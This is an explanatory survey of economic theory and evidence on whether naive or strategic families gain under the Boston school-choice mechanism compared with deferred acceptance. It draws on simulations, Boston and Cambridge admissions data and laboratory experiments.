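Laboratory evidence points against the third view. In *Aiding Applicants*, Basteck and Mantovani found a substantial gap under the Boston mechanism between subjects of higher and lower cognitive ability, both in the lists they chose and in their results. If deterring rivals were the stronger effect in that setting, the gap in results should have been small or reversed.

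Babaioff and colleagues offer their theorems as an explanation for why field studies disagree about who gains from the Boston mechanism. They cite Yinghua He's study of middle-school choice in Beijing as the only one they know of that found a relative gain for naive families. But a version of that study, *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing*, reports that sophisticated parents always lose more than naive ones from a switch to deferred acceptance. This would mean that sophisticated parents gain relative to naive ones under the Boston mechanism, so the study is weak evidence that being naive helps in practice.

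The authors think policymakers who care mainly about efficiency should probably adopt the Boston mechanism, since it takes some account of how strongly families feel about schools. But they think policymakers concerned with fairness should still favour deferred acceptance in most markets, because it is much easier for a family to avoid a crowded school than to become known for never doing so. They make an exception for markets with an unusual structure, where the Boston mechanism could help naive families at least as much as others. Naive families are often poorer, so in these markets it might even keep sought-after schools more diverse.

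## How the answer changes with the number of strategists and what they know

Pathak and Sönmez's propositions imply that, under strict priorities, a sophisticated applicant's advantage can only shrink as others become sophisticated, and that it vanishes once nobody is naive. Simulations in *Sophisticated Students in Boston Mechanism and Gale-Shapley Algorithm for School Choice Problem* (2021) are consistent with this, since sophisticated students were generally more likely to benefit from changing their lists when there were fewer of them. In the lottery market of Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, however, some sophisticated students gained when another student became sophisticated.

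### From an all-naive to an all-sophisticated district

*A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) compares the two extremes in a large random market. The market has n students and n schools with one seat each, and students' preferences and schools' priorities are random.

If everyone is naive, a student can get her first choice only in round 1, so the number of students who get their first choice equals the number of schools that at least one student lists first. The probability that none of the n students lists a given school first is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37. So about 63 percent of students get their first choice when n is large, a result Ortega credits to Pritchard and Wilson. Under other well-known efficient mechanisms, only 50 percent do.

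If everyone is sophisticated, the share of students who get their first choice tends to zero in every equilibrium as the number of students, n, grows. By Ergin and Sönmez's theorem, the equilibrium outcomes are the stable matchings, and no stable matching gives more students their first choice than deferred acceptance does. Under deferred acceptance, each school receives about log n applications (the natural logarithm), and a student keeps her first choice only if she has the highest priority among its applicants. The probability of that is about 1/log n, or roughly one in seven with 1,000 students.

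The average placement depends on which equilibrium the students reach. With 1,000 students, Ortega reports an average of 7th choice if all are naive and 145th choice in the worst equilibrium. These figures match log n and n/log n at n = 1,000, so they are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact averages. In the best equilibrium, which is the deferred acceptance outcome, the average is of order log n, as it is when all students are naive.

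It may seem odd that 63 percent of naive students get their first choice while the average student gets her 7th. Write ω_k for the share of students who still have no school when round k begins. A free school attracts nobody in that round with probability e^(−ω_k), so

ω₁ = 1 and ω_(k+1) = ω_k · e^(−ω_k).

The shares of students without a school at the start of the first four rounds are 1, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.20, so 63 percent get their first choice, 11 percent their second and 6 percent their third. In later rounds, the share falls about as fast as 1/k, where k is the round number. A student's rank equals the number of rounds she enters, so the average rank is the sum of these shares. The sum of 1/k up to n is about log n, so the average rank grows roughly as log n. A small group of students with very poor placements accounts for much of the average.

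In his later paper, Ortega proved that log n is the leading term under both mechanisms when everyone is truthful. He counted applications, whose total is the sum of all ranks because a student who gets her r-th choice has made r of them. Neither mechanism can stop until every school has received an application, and each application goes to a more or less random school. The total is therefore like the number of cereal boxes one must buy to collect all n coupons, which is about n log n. Priorities decide who gets rejected, but they hardly change how many applications it takes to reach the last empty school.

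In his simulations with 10,000 truthful students, described earlier, the Boston mechanism had a lower average rank than deferred acceptance, a difference the leading terms don't show. If all 10,000 students were sophisticated, their average rank under the Boston mechanism would be no better than the 9.7 under deferred acceptance, and could be around 1,000.

By Proposition 4, a naive student never loses by becoming sophisticated if the students reach the best equilibrium. Yet if every family learns to strategise, the average student ends up slightly worse off than when none do. A naive population does better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance, but that advantage disappears once students act on their own incentives.

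### Why Boston had almost one equilibrium

The best and worst equilibria are more than a hundred places apart in Ortega's market, but in Boston's data the choice of equilibrium changed the school assignment of fewer than one student on average.

Pathak and Sönmez gave one reason, that priorities for siblings and neighbours mostly go to families who want the school anyway. Random priorities conflict with preferences far more often.

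School size matters too. Çelebi considers a market with a fixed number of schools and so many students that every combination of preferences and priority scores occurs. By a theorem of Azevedo and Leshno, such a market has only one stable matching. Any stable matching can be described by a cutoff score at each school, with each student going to her favourite among the schools whose cutoffs she meets. If there were several stable matchings, the worst one for students would have cutoffs at least as high as the best one at every school, and higher at some. Some students would then meet a cutoff in the best matching but none in the worst, so the worst would leave more students without a seat. That is impossible, because all stable matchings leave the same number of students without a seat. A city with thousands of applicants and a few dozen schools is much closer to this case than to a market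 of one-seat schools.

Ortega's comparison also depends on the balance between students and seats. He cites a result of Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno that when students outnumber seats in a random market, every stable matching gives them an average rank as poor as the worst stable matching does in a balanced market. Deferred acceptance also produces a stable matching, so it does just as badly there, and strategising does not explain the poor average rank.

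I would therefore not apply the figure of 145 to a city like Boston.

Ortega notes that if the number of schools stays fixed while the number of applicants grows, few students get their first choice even when all are truthful, and strategising may then matter less. He leaves open what happens when students do not know one another's preferences, because the equilibria then need not be stable matchings.

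### Learning from last year's admissions

A single equilibrium is of little use to families who can't find it. In Çelebi's model, described earlier, families know only the scores that got students into each school in round 1 the year before. This is enough for them to reach the equilibrium over time, because the students a school admits in round 1 of year t are exactly those it would hold at step t of a version of deferred acceptance in which students skip schools that are certain to reject them. Cutoffs therefore never fall, and families stop changing their lists once deferred acceptance would have stopped.

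The Boston mechanism takes several cohorts of children to get through steps that deferred acceptance completes in one admissions season, and families must keep strategising every year after that.

Families who list truthfully in the first year act as if every school is within reach. Çelebi proved that a weaker optimism is enough: no family may start out believing that a cutoff is higher than truthful lists would have made it that year, but families don't have to underestimate cutoffs. If they are more pessimistic, they may cycle among outcomes that are better for no one and sometimes worse for everyone, as in the earlier example of three students with different favourites.

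Students can also be too hopeful about one school relative to another. In another of Çelebi's examples, five sophisticated students apply to schools a and b, which have one seat each.

| | Favourite | Score at a | Score at b |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | b | 5 | 3 |
| i2 | a | 3 | 5 |
| i3 | a | 2 | 4 |
| i4 | b | 0 | 1 |
| i5 | a | 1 | 0 |

The paper lists b as i5's favourite, but the play it describes is consistent only with a being her favourite. Deferred acceptance gives a to i1 and b to i2. Suppose everyone initially believes that a requires a score of 4 and b a score of 2. A student who thinks she can't get into either school lists her favourite.

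| Year | List a first | List b first | Admitted to a | Admitted to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i5 | i1, i2, i3, i4 | i5 | i2 |
| 2 | i1, i2, i3, i5 | i4 | i1 | i4 |
| 3 | i5 | i1, i2, i3, i4 | i5 | i2 |

Each year the crowd applies first to the school that was easy to get into the year before, so the stable matching never comes about. The other school admits its weakest applicant because nobody else listed it first.

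Cycling does not always make students worse off. In a third example, a student with no realistic chance at either of two schools keeps switching between them, always a year late. Under deferred acceptance, her applications would set off a chain of rejections in which two other students lose their favourite schools. Under the Boston mechanism, those two keep their favourites every year, and nobody does worse than under deferred acceptance.

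How seriously to take the cycles depends on what real families believe. Families in New Haven, Connecticut, did misjudge their chances of admission, but the families in the model are rather slow to anticipate what others will do. In year 2 of the example, i2 could have gotten b by foreseeing that the others would abandon it.

### Thinking only a few steps ahead

Zhang (2017) studied families who do foresee such things, but only up to a point. The work began as a doctoral thesis chapter and appeared as *Level-k reasoning in school choice* (2021). It uses a model from experimental game theory in which a level-0 student is naive, a level-1 student submits the best list against naive rivals, a level-2 student submits the best list against level-1 rivals, and so on. Priorities are strict, and everyone knows everyone's preferences and priorities.

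Zhang's example has three students and three schools with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 prefers | a | b | c |
| i2 prefers | a | b | c |
| i3 prefers | b | a | c |
| Priority at a | i3 | i1 | i2 |
| Priority at b | i2 | i1 | i3 |
| Priority at c | i1 | i2 | i3 |

The next table gives the school that each student would list first at each level.

| Level | i1 | i2 | i3 |
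|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | a | b |
| 1 | a | b | b |
| 2 | a | b | a |
| 3 and above | c | b | a |

At level 1, i2 sees that i1 will beat her to a, and that she can beat i3 to b. At level 2, i3 anticipates this and lists a first, since she has the highest priority there. At level 3, i1 realises that she can get neither a nor b. The last row is the deferred acceptance outcome. Zhang proved that this always happens. Each further level of reasoning works like another round of deferred acceptance, and a student never lists first a school she likes less than the one deferred acceptance would give her.

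Thinking further ahead can still hurt i1. If all three students are naive, she gets a, her first choice. If she alone reasons at level 3, she expects her rivals to be at level 2, so she gives up on a and b and lists c first. Her rivals are in fact naive, so she could have had a, but she gets c, her last choice.

Zhang therefore also considered better-informed students, who know the true level of everyone below them and assume that everyone else is one level below themselves. In this version, students at a high enough level do at least as well as under deferred acceptance, whatever the levels of the others. If every student is either naive or at such a level, the outcome is the best equilibrium of Pathak and Sönmez, so their main results follow. This is another reason to focus on that equilibrium, because students who reason step by step from truthful lists reach it without coordinating.

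With students at intermediate levels, the first half of Proposition 4 can fail. In an example with six students, i1 is naive, i2 is at level 2 and the rest are at high levels. i2 wastes her first choice on a school she can't get, and i1 is admitted to her own third choice one round before i2 would have applied there. If i1 becomes fully strategic, i2 notices that i1 would beat her to the school she was going to list first. i2 then lists i1's third choice instead, where i2 has priority, and i1 falls to her fourth.

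To see how often sophistication helps, Zhang simulated markets with 1,000 students and 20 schools of 50 seats. Levels followed a distribution that fits many laboratory experiments, with about 14 percent of students naive and 27 percent each at levels 1 and 2. The table gives the average rank of the school each student got when preferences were moderately correlated across students and priorities across schools. Strategists changed only their first choice and listed the other schools truthfully.

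| Level | Boston mechanism, all rivals assumed one level down | Boston mechanism, better-informed beliefs | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

Naive students lose 1.4 places on average compared with deferred acceptance, though about a fifth of them do better under the Boston mechanism. With the cruder beliefs, the advantage peaks at levels 2 and 3 and then declines, because students at higher levels overestimate their rivals and list schools too cautiously.

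Students at level 1 face the most risk. They avoid the schools that naive students crowd into, but many of them pick the same alternatives and miss out. Their lower choices then matter a great deal. When Zhang had the strategists fill in the rest of their lists at random, students at level 1 got about their 7th choice on average, worse than naive students. Real families who know one trick probably fall between these two cases.

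Zhang also disputes how much the 2011 result of Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues depends on what families don't know. In their market, schools have no priorities and students with the same values behave alike, so a strategist who knows how values are distributed knows nearly everything she needs. On this account, naive students gain there because of the shared ranking and the lack of priorities, and the strategists' ignorance of one another matters little. The examples of Babaioff and colleagues support this, since naive students gain in them even though everybody's preferences are known. It matters more whether a strategist knows her own place in the queue.

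### When strategists can choose a district

Proposition 4 also assumes that a student who becomes sophisticated was already competing in the same market. Gonczarowski and colleagues instead let some students apply in either of two districts. In their example, mentioned earlier, schools a and b belong to a district that uses deferred acceptance, and c, d, e and f belong to one that uses the Boston mechanism. Each school has one seat. Student i3 is sophisticated, and i1, i4 and i5 are naive.

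| | Preferences | School if i2 is naive | School if i2 is sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | a | a | a |
| i2 | a, c, d, b | b | d |
| i3 | b, e | e | b |
| i4 | c | c | c |
| i5 | d, f | d | f |

Student i2 has lower priority than i1 at a and than i4 at c, but higher priority than i3 at b and than i5 at d. Strategising helps i2 only in the district with the Boston mechanism, so she goes there once she learns how. She lists d first and takes the seat from i5, and the seat she leaves at b goes to i3. The existing strategist, i3, gains when i2 also becomes a strategist because i2 now competes with i5 instead of with her. The loser is i5, who is naive and falls from her first choice to her second.

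In a single district, a group such as Boston's West Zone Parents Group had nothing to gain by teaching outsiders to strategize. Here it might, but Gonczarowski and colleagues doubt that this would change much in practice, because a group has no obvious way to tell which outsiders its members would benefit from teaching.

The freedom to choose a district has similar effects. Suppose a student holds a seat in her home district but would prefer one in the other district. If she becomes able to apply there, she leaves, and someone else gets her seat. Gonczarowski and colleagues proved that in large random markets a constant share of students would benefit if some other student gained this freedom, and a constant share would benefit if some other student lost it. Both results hold for naive and sophisticated students, whichever of the two mechanisms each district uses. Families who can afford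 to move, or will risk a false address, have this freedom, which skill in ranking schools does not provide.

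## Who ranks schools naively: evidence from Boston and the laboratory

All of these results assume that families divide into naive and sophisticated. This is hard to check with real families because a district sees their lists but not their true preferences. Some researchers have therefore looked for lists that would be a mistake whatever the family wanted. Others have paid laboratory subjects according to the school they get, so the experimenter knows their preferences.

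### A mistake that shows on the list

Boston's school officials at first doubted that parents strategised, and they gave a team of economists the city's records to check whether they did. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports the results. Its main figures cover the 15,135 children who applied on time for kindergarten, grade 6 or grade 9 in 2001–02, each of whom could list up to five schools.

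A school is overdemanded if more students list it first than it has seats. Such a school fills in round 1, so nobody who lists it second can get in. Listing it second also delays every school further down by one round, and some of those may fill in the meantime, so deleting it can only help. Listing an overdemanded school first may be a sensible gamble, but listing another one second is a mistake whatever the family's preferences.

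| 2001–02 | Kindergarten | Grade 6 | Grade 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,326 | 5,429 | 6,380 | 15,135 |
| Listed overdemanded schools first and second | 715 | 1,412 | 783 | 2,910 |
| Of these, got no school on their list | 174 | 404 | 204 | 782 |
| Of those, would have got one by deleting the second choice | 10 | 7 | 46 | 63 |

Nineteen percent of applicants made the mistake, and 27 percent of those got none of the schools they listed, compared with about 6 percent of all applicants. That comparison exaggerates the damage, because more than a third of all applicants took a guaranteed seat, usually at the school they already attended, and ran no risk.

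The last row shows the harm from the mistake itself, which is small. Only 63 students, 8 percent of those left without a listed school, would have got one by deleting the wasted choice and changing nothing else. The rest would still have been left without one, because the schools lower on their lists had no seat for them even a round earlier. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues treat the 63 as a lower bound on the harm. They do not estimate what share of families were naive, because there are many other ways to strategise badly and most do not show on a list.

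### Families who avoided the mistake

The same records show that many parents knew the rule. The Lyndon, a popular elementary school in the West Zone, had 50 seats, and 151 students listed it first but only 45 listed it second. The Quincy had 112 seats, and 187 students listed it first but only 35 listed it second. At the other schools in those zones, the drop from first to second choices was much smaller. Parents evidently also looked at the previous year's numbers. Across all the city's elementary schools from 2000–01 to 2003–04, the gap between a school's first and second choices was 0.75 students wider for each first-choice applicant beyond its capacity the year before.

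The officials knew more about strategic ranking than they realised. When the economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, the officials said of course not, since nobody could get in without priority.

The pattern was much weaker at schools that took children from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 students listed it first. Another 536 listed it second and 388 third, and none of them had any chance of a seat there. At a public hearing in 2005, a parent who had been through the process twelve times with four children said they had never listed the Timilty, because doing so raised the risk of getting none of the schools on their list.

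Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, in a longer version of the paper from January 2006, suggest that this depends on whom parents talk to. A family applying to the school around the corner probably knows neighbours who have applied there before, while a family applying across town may not. If that is right, the same parents could be sophisticated about one school and naive about another.

### Mistake or fair gamble

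A list that was reasonable when the family wrote it can still turn out badly, because whether a school is overdemanded depends on what everyone else submits, which nobody knows in advance. In January 2005 a member of the West Zone Parents Group asked whether the Philbrick school would be safe as a second choice. Another member answered that it would have been safe on the previous year's numbers, but that in the year her own family applied, only first-choice applicants got in. These were about the best-informed parents in the city. If Philbrick had then filled in round 1, a family that listed it second below another overdemanded school would have made the same mistake as the 2,910 applicants of 2001–02, however carefully it had checked.

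A family loses nothing by listing a doubtful school second if its third choice never fills before round 3. The parent who gave the advice about the Philbrick also said this would be fine if the third choice were very safe.

The objection applies more strongly to a second exercise in the January version. For each unassigned student who had listed at least two schools, the economists deleted schools from the top of the list, one at a time, to see whether the student would then have got a school further down. This was true of 64 percent of these students in kindergarten, 61 percent in grade 6 and 84 percent in grade 9. For most of those who would have got a school, deleting the first choice was enough.

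These percentages are weak evidence of naivety because they use the lottery numbers the students drew, which no family knew when it applied. A family with an even chance of getting into its favourite school may be right to try for it, though half of such families will lose. The exercise also changes only one list at a time, and the authors point out that students who all followed the same advice would compete with one another for seats.

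The paper therefore also looks at a narrower group of 458 students. They ranked overdemanded schools first and second, had no priority at the first beyond their lottery number, got none of the schools they listed, and still stayed in the public system. The authors argue that because these students stayed, they are unlikely to have been gambling with a private school as a fallback.

| | Children in the group | Subsidised lunch: group / all applicants | Black: group / all applicants |
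|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 66 | 71% / 69% | 60% / 40% |
| Grade 6 | 249 | 81% / 78% | 62% / 48% |
| Grade 9 | 143 | 71% / 65% | 59% / 48% |

The table covers only applicants who made the mistake and then had bad luck, so it is an imperfect guide to who makes the mistake. These applicants differ little from others in family income, roughly measured by subsidised lunch, but more clearly in race. The paper describes the share of Black students as slightly higher, but in kindergarten it is 20 percentage points higher, though that figure is based on only 66 children. Living near the best-organised parents did not protect applicants. The West Zone, where those parents live, had 30 percent of kindergarten applicants but 39 percent of this group, probably because competition for its schools was the fiercest.

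The district sent a child who got no listed school to the nearest school with a free seat. In the kindergarten group, 63 percent of pupils at the schools these children ended up attending passed the state reading test, against 73 percent at the schools their families had listed. The figures were 63 and 82 percent for grade 6, and 23 and 32 percent for grade 9. These comparisons cover all unassigned children who stayed, whatever their lists looked like.

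### Students with known preferences

Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School Choice: An Experimental Study*, avoided having to guess students' preferences by assigning them. They recruited 432 students at the University of Michigan and divided them into groups of 36, each with 36 seats at seven imaginary schools. Schools A and B had three seats each and the other five had six each. Every subject lived in one school's district and had priority there, and a lottery broke ties. A third of the subjects faced the Boston mechanism, a third deferred acceptance, and a third another strategy-proof mechanism that lets students trade priorities. Each subject ranked the schools once, knowing her own payoffs but nobody else's.

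In the "designed" version, subjects' preferences depended on school quality, distance and chance. A subject earned $16 for a seat at her favourite school, then $13, $11, $9, $7 and $5, down to $2 for her least favourite. Competition was severe because 32 of the 36 subjects had school A or B as their favourite, and those two schools had six seats between them. In the "random" version the payoffs had no pattern, so subjects competed less.

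| Share who ranked truthfully | Designed | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism | 14% | 28% |
| Deferred acceptance | 72% | 56% |

The two rows use slightly different standards for truthfulness. Under the Boston mechanism, a subject usually had to rank all seven schools in the right order to count as truthful. Under deferred acceptance, she had to rank them correctly only down to her district school, where she was guaranteed a place. A comparison that avoids this problem shows the same pattern. Two-thirds of subjects moved their district school up the list under the Boston mechanism, compared with about one in nine under deferred acceptance.

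This is good evidence that people respond to the incentive even without coaching, but weaker evidence about how many are naive. Thirty of the 144 subjects under the Boston mechanism ranked truthfully, but for some of them the truthful list may well have been the best one. All the subjects whose favourite was their own district school ranked truthfully, and they had nothing to gain by doing otherwise.

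Most of those who strategised followed rules of thumb. About 19 percent kept their true favourite first and put a safer school second or third, as Minneapolis advised parents to do. Putting a favourite first works when there is a fair chance of getting it. In the random version, this strategy earned $14.00 on average, against $12.50 for other untruthful lists. In the designed version it earned $10.97 against $11.24, which is no real difference.

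The experiment also quantified Ergin and Sönmez's complaint about first-choice statistics. Under the Boston mechanism, 71 percent of subjects got the school they listed first, much like the figures that districts advertised, but only 28 percent got their true favourite. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because in the designed version no mechanism could have given more than ten of the 36 subjects their favourite.

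Subjects in this experiment knew nothing about their rivals. Pais and Pintér (2006), in *School Choice and Information*, ran the same three mechanisms while varying what subjects knew, and found that subjects were much more likely to rank truthfully when they lacked information about the others. Some truthful lists, then, come from people who would strategise if they knew whom they were up against. A family in Boston would get the same result whether it ranked truthfully out of naivety or for lack of information. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish the two, because a strategy-proof mechanism protects against both kinds of error.

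### Lower-ability subjects and the worst school

In *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, Basteck and Mantovani (2018) had 192 students apply for schools under the Boston mechanism or deferred acceptance, and measured their cognitive ability with Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. Under the Boston mechanism, lower-ability subjects earned less and were overrepresented at the worst school. Under deferred acceptance, the difference in earnings was smaller and the schools were more evenly mixed by ability. They later tried to narrow the gap under the Boston mechanism by giving subjects information.

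This fits the first of the three theories, in which sophisticated students gain at the expense of naive ones, but it doesn't test that theory directly. Low ability isn't the same as naivety, because a subject who scores badly may well try to strategise and get it wrong.

Average earnings, however, were higher under the Boston mechanism, and weaker subjects got a smaller share of that larger total. The higher average agrees with the lottery models, in which the Boston mechanism directs seats to the students who value them most, but not with Chen and Sönmez. Their estimated average payoffs in the designed version were $11.15 under the Boston mechanism and $11.71 under deferred acceptance. In their random version the two were nearly equal, at $12.84 and $12.79. Later work has questioned the ranking in their experiment because it depends on how one recombines subjects into new groups to estimate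 the averages. The laboratory evidence does not settle which mechanism gives the higher average.

### When truthful ranking is itself an equilibrium

A naive applicant loses nothing when ranking schools truthfully is the best strategy. Featherstone and Niederle tested the same subjects in one market where truthful ranking is best and one where it is not. The subjects were 55 Stanford undergraduates in groups of five, and each group used one mechanism throughout. They played 15 rounds in the first market and 15 in the second, with feedback after each round.

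In the first market, every student prefers the Gold school to Silver and Silver to Bronze. The payoffs are 100, 67 and 25 points, and a student who gets no school earns nothing. Gold has two seats, and Silver and Bronze have one each. Three "Top" students have priority over two "Average" students at every school, and lotteries break the remaining ties.

Under the Boston mechanism the Average students have no hope of Gold, so they should list Silver first. Since Silver then fills in round 1, a Top student should list Gold first and Bronze second. She gets Gold with probability 2/3. If she misses it, Bronze is still free in round 2, so she expects

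(2/3) · 100 + (1/3) · 25 = 75.

If she lists Silver second, as she truly prefers, and the losing Average student takes Bronze in round 2, her expected payoff is only 66.7, or 11 percent less. In Boston, 2,910 applicants made the same error.

The Average students learned almost at once not to rank schools truthfully, and only 1 percent of their lists in the last five rounds were truthful. Most Top students never learned to rank Bronze second. Two-thirds of their lists were still truthful at the end, and only 27 percent had Bronze in second place. In the four groups where ranking Bronze second was the Top students' best response throughout the last five rounds, only 2 of the 12 Top students did so in at least four of those rounds.

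These were able students with 15 chances to learn. It is easy to see that one shouldn't waste a first choice on a school that is out of reach, but harder to see that one shouldn't waste a second choice on a school that will already be full. The theory divides people into those who always find the best list and those who always rank schools truthfully, but most of the Top students did what looked sensible for the first choice and gave no further thought to the rest of the list.

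In the second market there were four schools with one seat each, and the computer drew every student's preferences at random. Students could not predict which schools would be popular, so they had no reason to avoid any of them, and truthful ranking was an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism as well as under deferred acceptance. Subjects ranked truthfully 58 percent of the time under the Boston mechanism and 66 percent under deferred acceptance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If everyone were truthful, 61 percent would get their favourite school under the Boston mechanism, against 33 percent under deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school. In the experiment, too, significantly more subjects got their favourite under the Boston mechanism.

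So in some markets, naive applicants do well under the Boston mechanism and would gain nothing from learning to rank strategically. The paper warns against generalizing this result because it depends on demand being spread evenly over the schools, which is not the case in a city where hundreds of families want the same 50 seats. The experiment also found an error that the theory leaves out. About four in ten lists were untruthful, even though ranking truthfully was the best strategy. In 12 percent of lists under the Boston mechanism, the subject had simply swapped her first and second choices.

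### Parents instead of students

Nearly all of these experiments use undergraduates, who have never had to find a school for a child. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, along with 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools, and a parent earned £55 for her favourite school and £2 for her least favourite. Each subject could see how many others had priority over her at each school and how many had that school as their favourite.

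The parents faced either deferred acceptance, a variant of it that removes some of its inefficiency, or a mechanism that ignores priorities and minimizes the sum of everyone's ranks. None faced the Boston mechanism, so the experiment shows how well parents handle a ranking task but not how they would do under the mechanism where naivety is supposed to hurt them most.

Under deferred acceptance, 26 percent of parents and 22 percent of students ranked schools truthfully. The two groups differed more in the kind of error they made. Some subjects had high enough priority at their favourite school to be certain of admission, so failing to list it first was a clear mistake. One of 24 parents made this mistake under deferred acceptance, compared with 16 of 48 students. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Experiments with students may therefore exaggerate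 how often real parents make elementary mistakes.

Parents still ranked schools strategically under deferred acceptance, where no untruthful list helped anyone, and 13 percent of parents got a worse school as a result, by more than two places on average. Subjects who scored higher on Raven's matrices were less likely to rank truthfully. This tendency may help a family under the Boston mechanism, but it doesn't fit well with the theorists' sophisticated applicant, who knows when to rank truthfully.

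### Honest lists from families with somewhere else to go

As Babaioff and colleagues noted, a family may also rank honestly because it has a good alternative outside the system. Suppose a family values a popular school a at 10, a less popular school b at 6, and the school the district will assign if it gets neither at 0. Listing a first gives a one-third chance of a, listing b first gives a two-thirds chance of b, and whichever it lists second will be full. The family does better to list b first, for an expected value of 4 rather than about 3.3. If it also has a place at a private school that it values at 5, it does better to list a first, for an expected value of about 6.7 rather than 5.7.

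| Expected value | No private place | Private place worth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| List a first | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| List b first | 4.0 | 5.7 |

With the private place, the family does best to list schools in its true order of preference, because the private school still provides half the value of a if the family doesn't get into a. Without the private place, the family should list b instead of its favourite, a.

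Akbarpour, Kapor, Neilson and colleagues (2022) generalized this for markets in which schools have no priorities. They showed that a student always prefers a manipulable mechanism such as Boston's to a strategy-proof one if and only if she has such an outside option. The example suggests that this is partly because families without a private place list b first, which leaves fewer rivals at a for families that have one.

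This makes truthful lists hard to interpret. Two families may both rank the popular school first, one because it doesn't understand the risk and the other because it can do so safely. The Boston mechanism harms the first family and benefits the second, even though they submit identical lists. A researcher who counts both as naive will overestimate the share of naive families and underestimate how much naivety harms them.

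The Boston records contain signs of both naive and sophisticated applicants. Half of the kindergarten applicants who got no listed school left the public system (61 percent in the West Zone), compared with 14 percent of all kindergarten applicants. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues could not tell whether these families had planned to leave if they got no listed school or left because they were disappointed. Most had listed three or more schools, which a family planning to leave would have had less reason to do, but Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive. Economists who estimate the share of naive families in a whole city face the same problem, so they have to make assumptions about what each family would do if it got no seat.

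## Estimating preferences when some lists are strategic

To measure who gains from the Boston mechanism in a real city, an economist needs to know which schools families prefer, but the lists they submit are poor evidence of that. Suppose school A admits a first-choice applicant with probability 0.2 and school B with probability 0.9. Neither has seats left for second choices, and the fallback is worth 0. A family may then list B first even if it prefers A.

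Suppose a family has a 0.9 chance of admission to school B if it lists B first and a 0.2 chance at school A if it lists A first, and it lists B first. If the family is naive, it values B more than A. If it is sophisticated, its choice shows only that 0.9 times the value of B exceeds 0.2 times the value of A, so it may value A up to four and a half times as much as B. A list with A first is also ambiguous. A naive family that submits it prefers A, while a sophisticated one values A more than four and a half times as much as B.

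Collecting more lists doesn't help. If s is the share of sophisticated families, then

share listing A first = (1 − s) · (share who prefer A) + s · (share who value A more than 4.5 times as much as B).

The district observes only the left-hand side. If 30 percent of families list A first, each row of this table is consistent with the lists.

| Sophisticated families | Prefer A | Value A more than 4.5 times as much as B |
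|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Anything up to 30% |
| Half | 40% | 20% |
| All | 60% | 30% |

School A is the favourite of a minority in the first row and a clear majority in the last. Mistakes of this kind can affect policy. Boston once used the number of applications to a school as a formal measure of its performance, which would have penalised a good school that families avoided because it was hard to get into.

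### Do Cambridge families strategise?

*Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2018) develops a general way to recover preferences from such lists and applies it to kindergarten admissions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 2004–05 to 2008–09. About 400 children a year applied to 13 schools under a version of the Boston mechanism, and families could list up to three programmes. Siblings of current pupils had the highest priority, followed by children for whom the school was one of the two nearest, and a lottery broke ties. Most schools kept separate seats for children who qualified for subsidised lunch, about a third of applicants, and for the "paid-lunch" children who did not.

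Agarwal and Somaini first tested whether families strategised. A family loses its proximity priority at a distance halfway between its second and third nearest schools. If everyone listed truthfully, the share of families listing a school first should fall smoothly with distance through that point. Instead, it dropped by 5.75 percentage points there. At the seven schools that usually turned applicants away, the drop was 7.3 points, and 11.1 among paid-lunch families. At the other schools it was about 2 points, which could be chance. They found no jump halfway between the nearest and second nearest schools, where priority doesn't change.

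This is strong evidence against the assumption that everyone lists truthfully, but it doesn't show that everyone strategises, or that those who do so strategise well. Families could also have chosen their homes to get priority at a school they liked, which would produce a jump even if every list were truthful. Agarwal and Somaini found no sign of this in house prices or in the number of families on either side of the boundaries.

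### A list as a choice among lotteries

The method treats each list as a lottery ticket. A list R gives a family some chance of a seat at each school, and these chances form a probability distribution L(R). If v is the family's value for each school, with being left unassigned worth 0, the expected utility of R is v · L(R), the sum of each value times its probability. A family that chooses well submits R only if

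v · L(R) ≥ v · L(R′) for every other list R′ it could have submitted.

In the example, listing A first gives chances of 0.2 at A and 0 at B, and listing B first gives 0 and 0.9, so the inequality is the 2/9 condition again. Cambridge families had 1,885 possible lists, so each submitted list yields 1,884 inequalities. Together, these inequalities limit the family's values to one region of the possible values. The regions for different lists overlap only at their edges, where a family is indifferent between two lists.

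To write down these inequalities, the economist needs to know each family's chances of admission, or at least what the family thought they were. In their baseline, Agarwal and Somaini assume that families know their true chances but not the other families' lists or the lottery numbers. They estimated the chances by simulation, drawing rival applicants at random from the actual ones, with their lists and priorities, giving them lottery numbers and running the mechanism. They recorded the score a student would have needed at each school, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

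The score combines the three things that decide admission in Cambridge:

score = [3 − r + (t + ν)/4] / 3.

Here r is the school's position on the list, t is 0 for no priority, 1 for proximity, 2 for a sibling and 3 for both, and ν is a lottery number between 0 and 1. A student with no priority and a lottery number of 0.5 who lists a school first scores 0.71, while one with both priorities and the best possible lottery number who lists it second scores 0.67. As usual under the Boston mechanism, neither priority nor luck can make up for a lower position on the list.

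The same 1,000 runs give the chances for all 1,885 lists, because the cutoff scores determine the chances for any list. Counting how families who submitted each list fared would not have worked, because there were only 2,129 students for the 1,885 possible lists.

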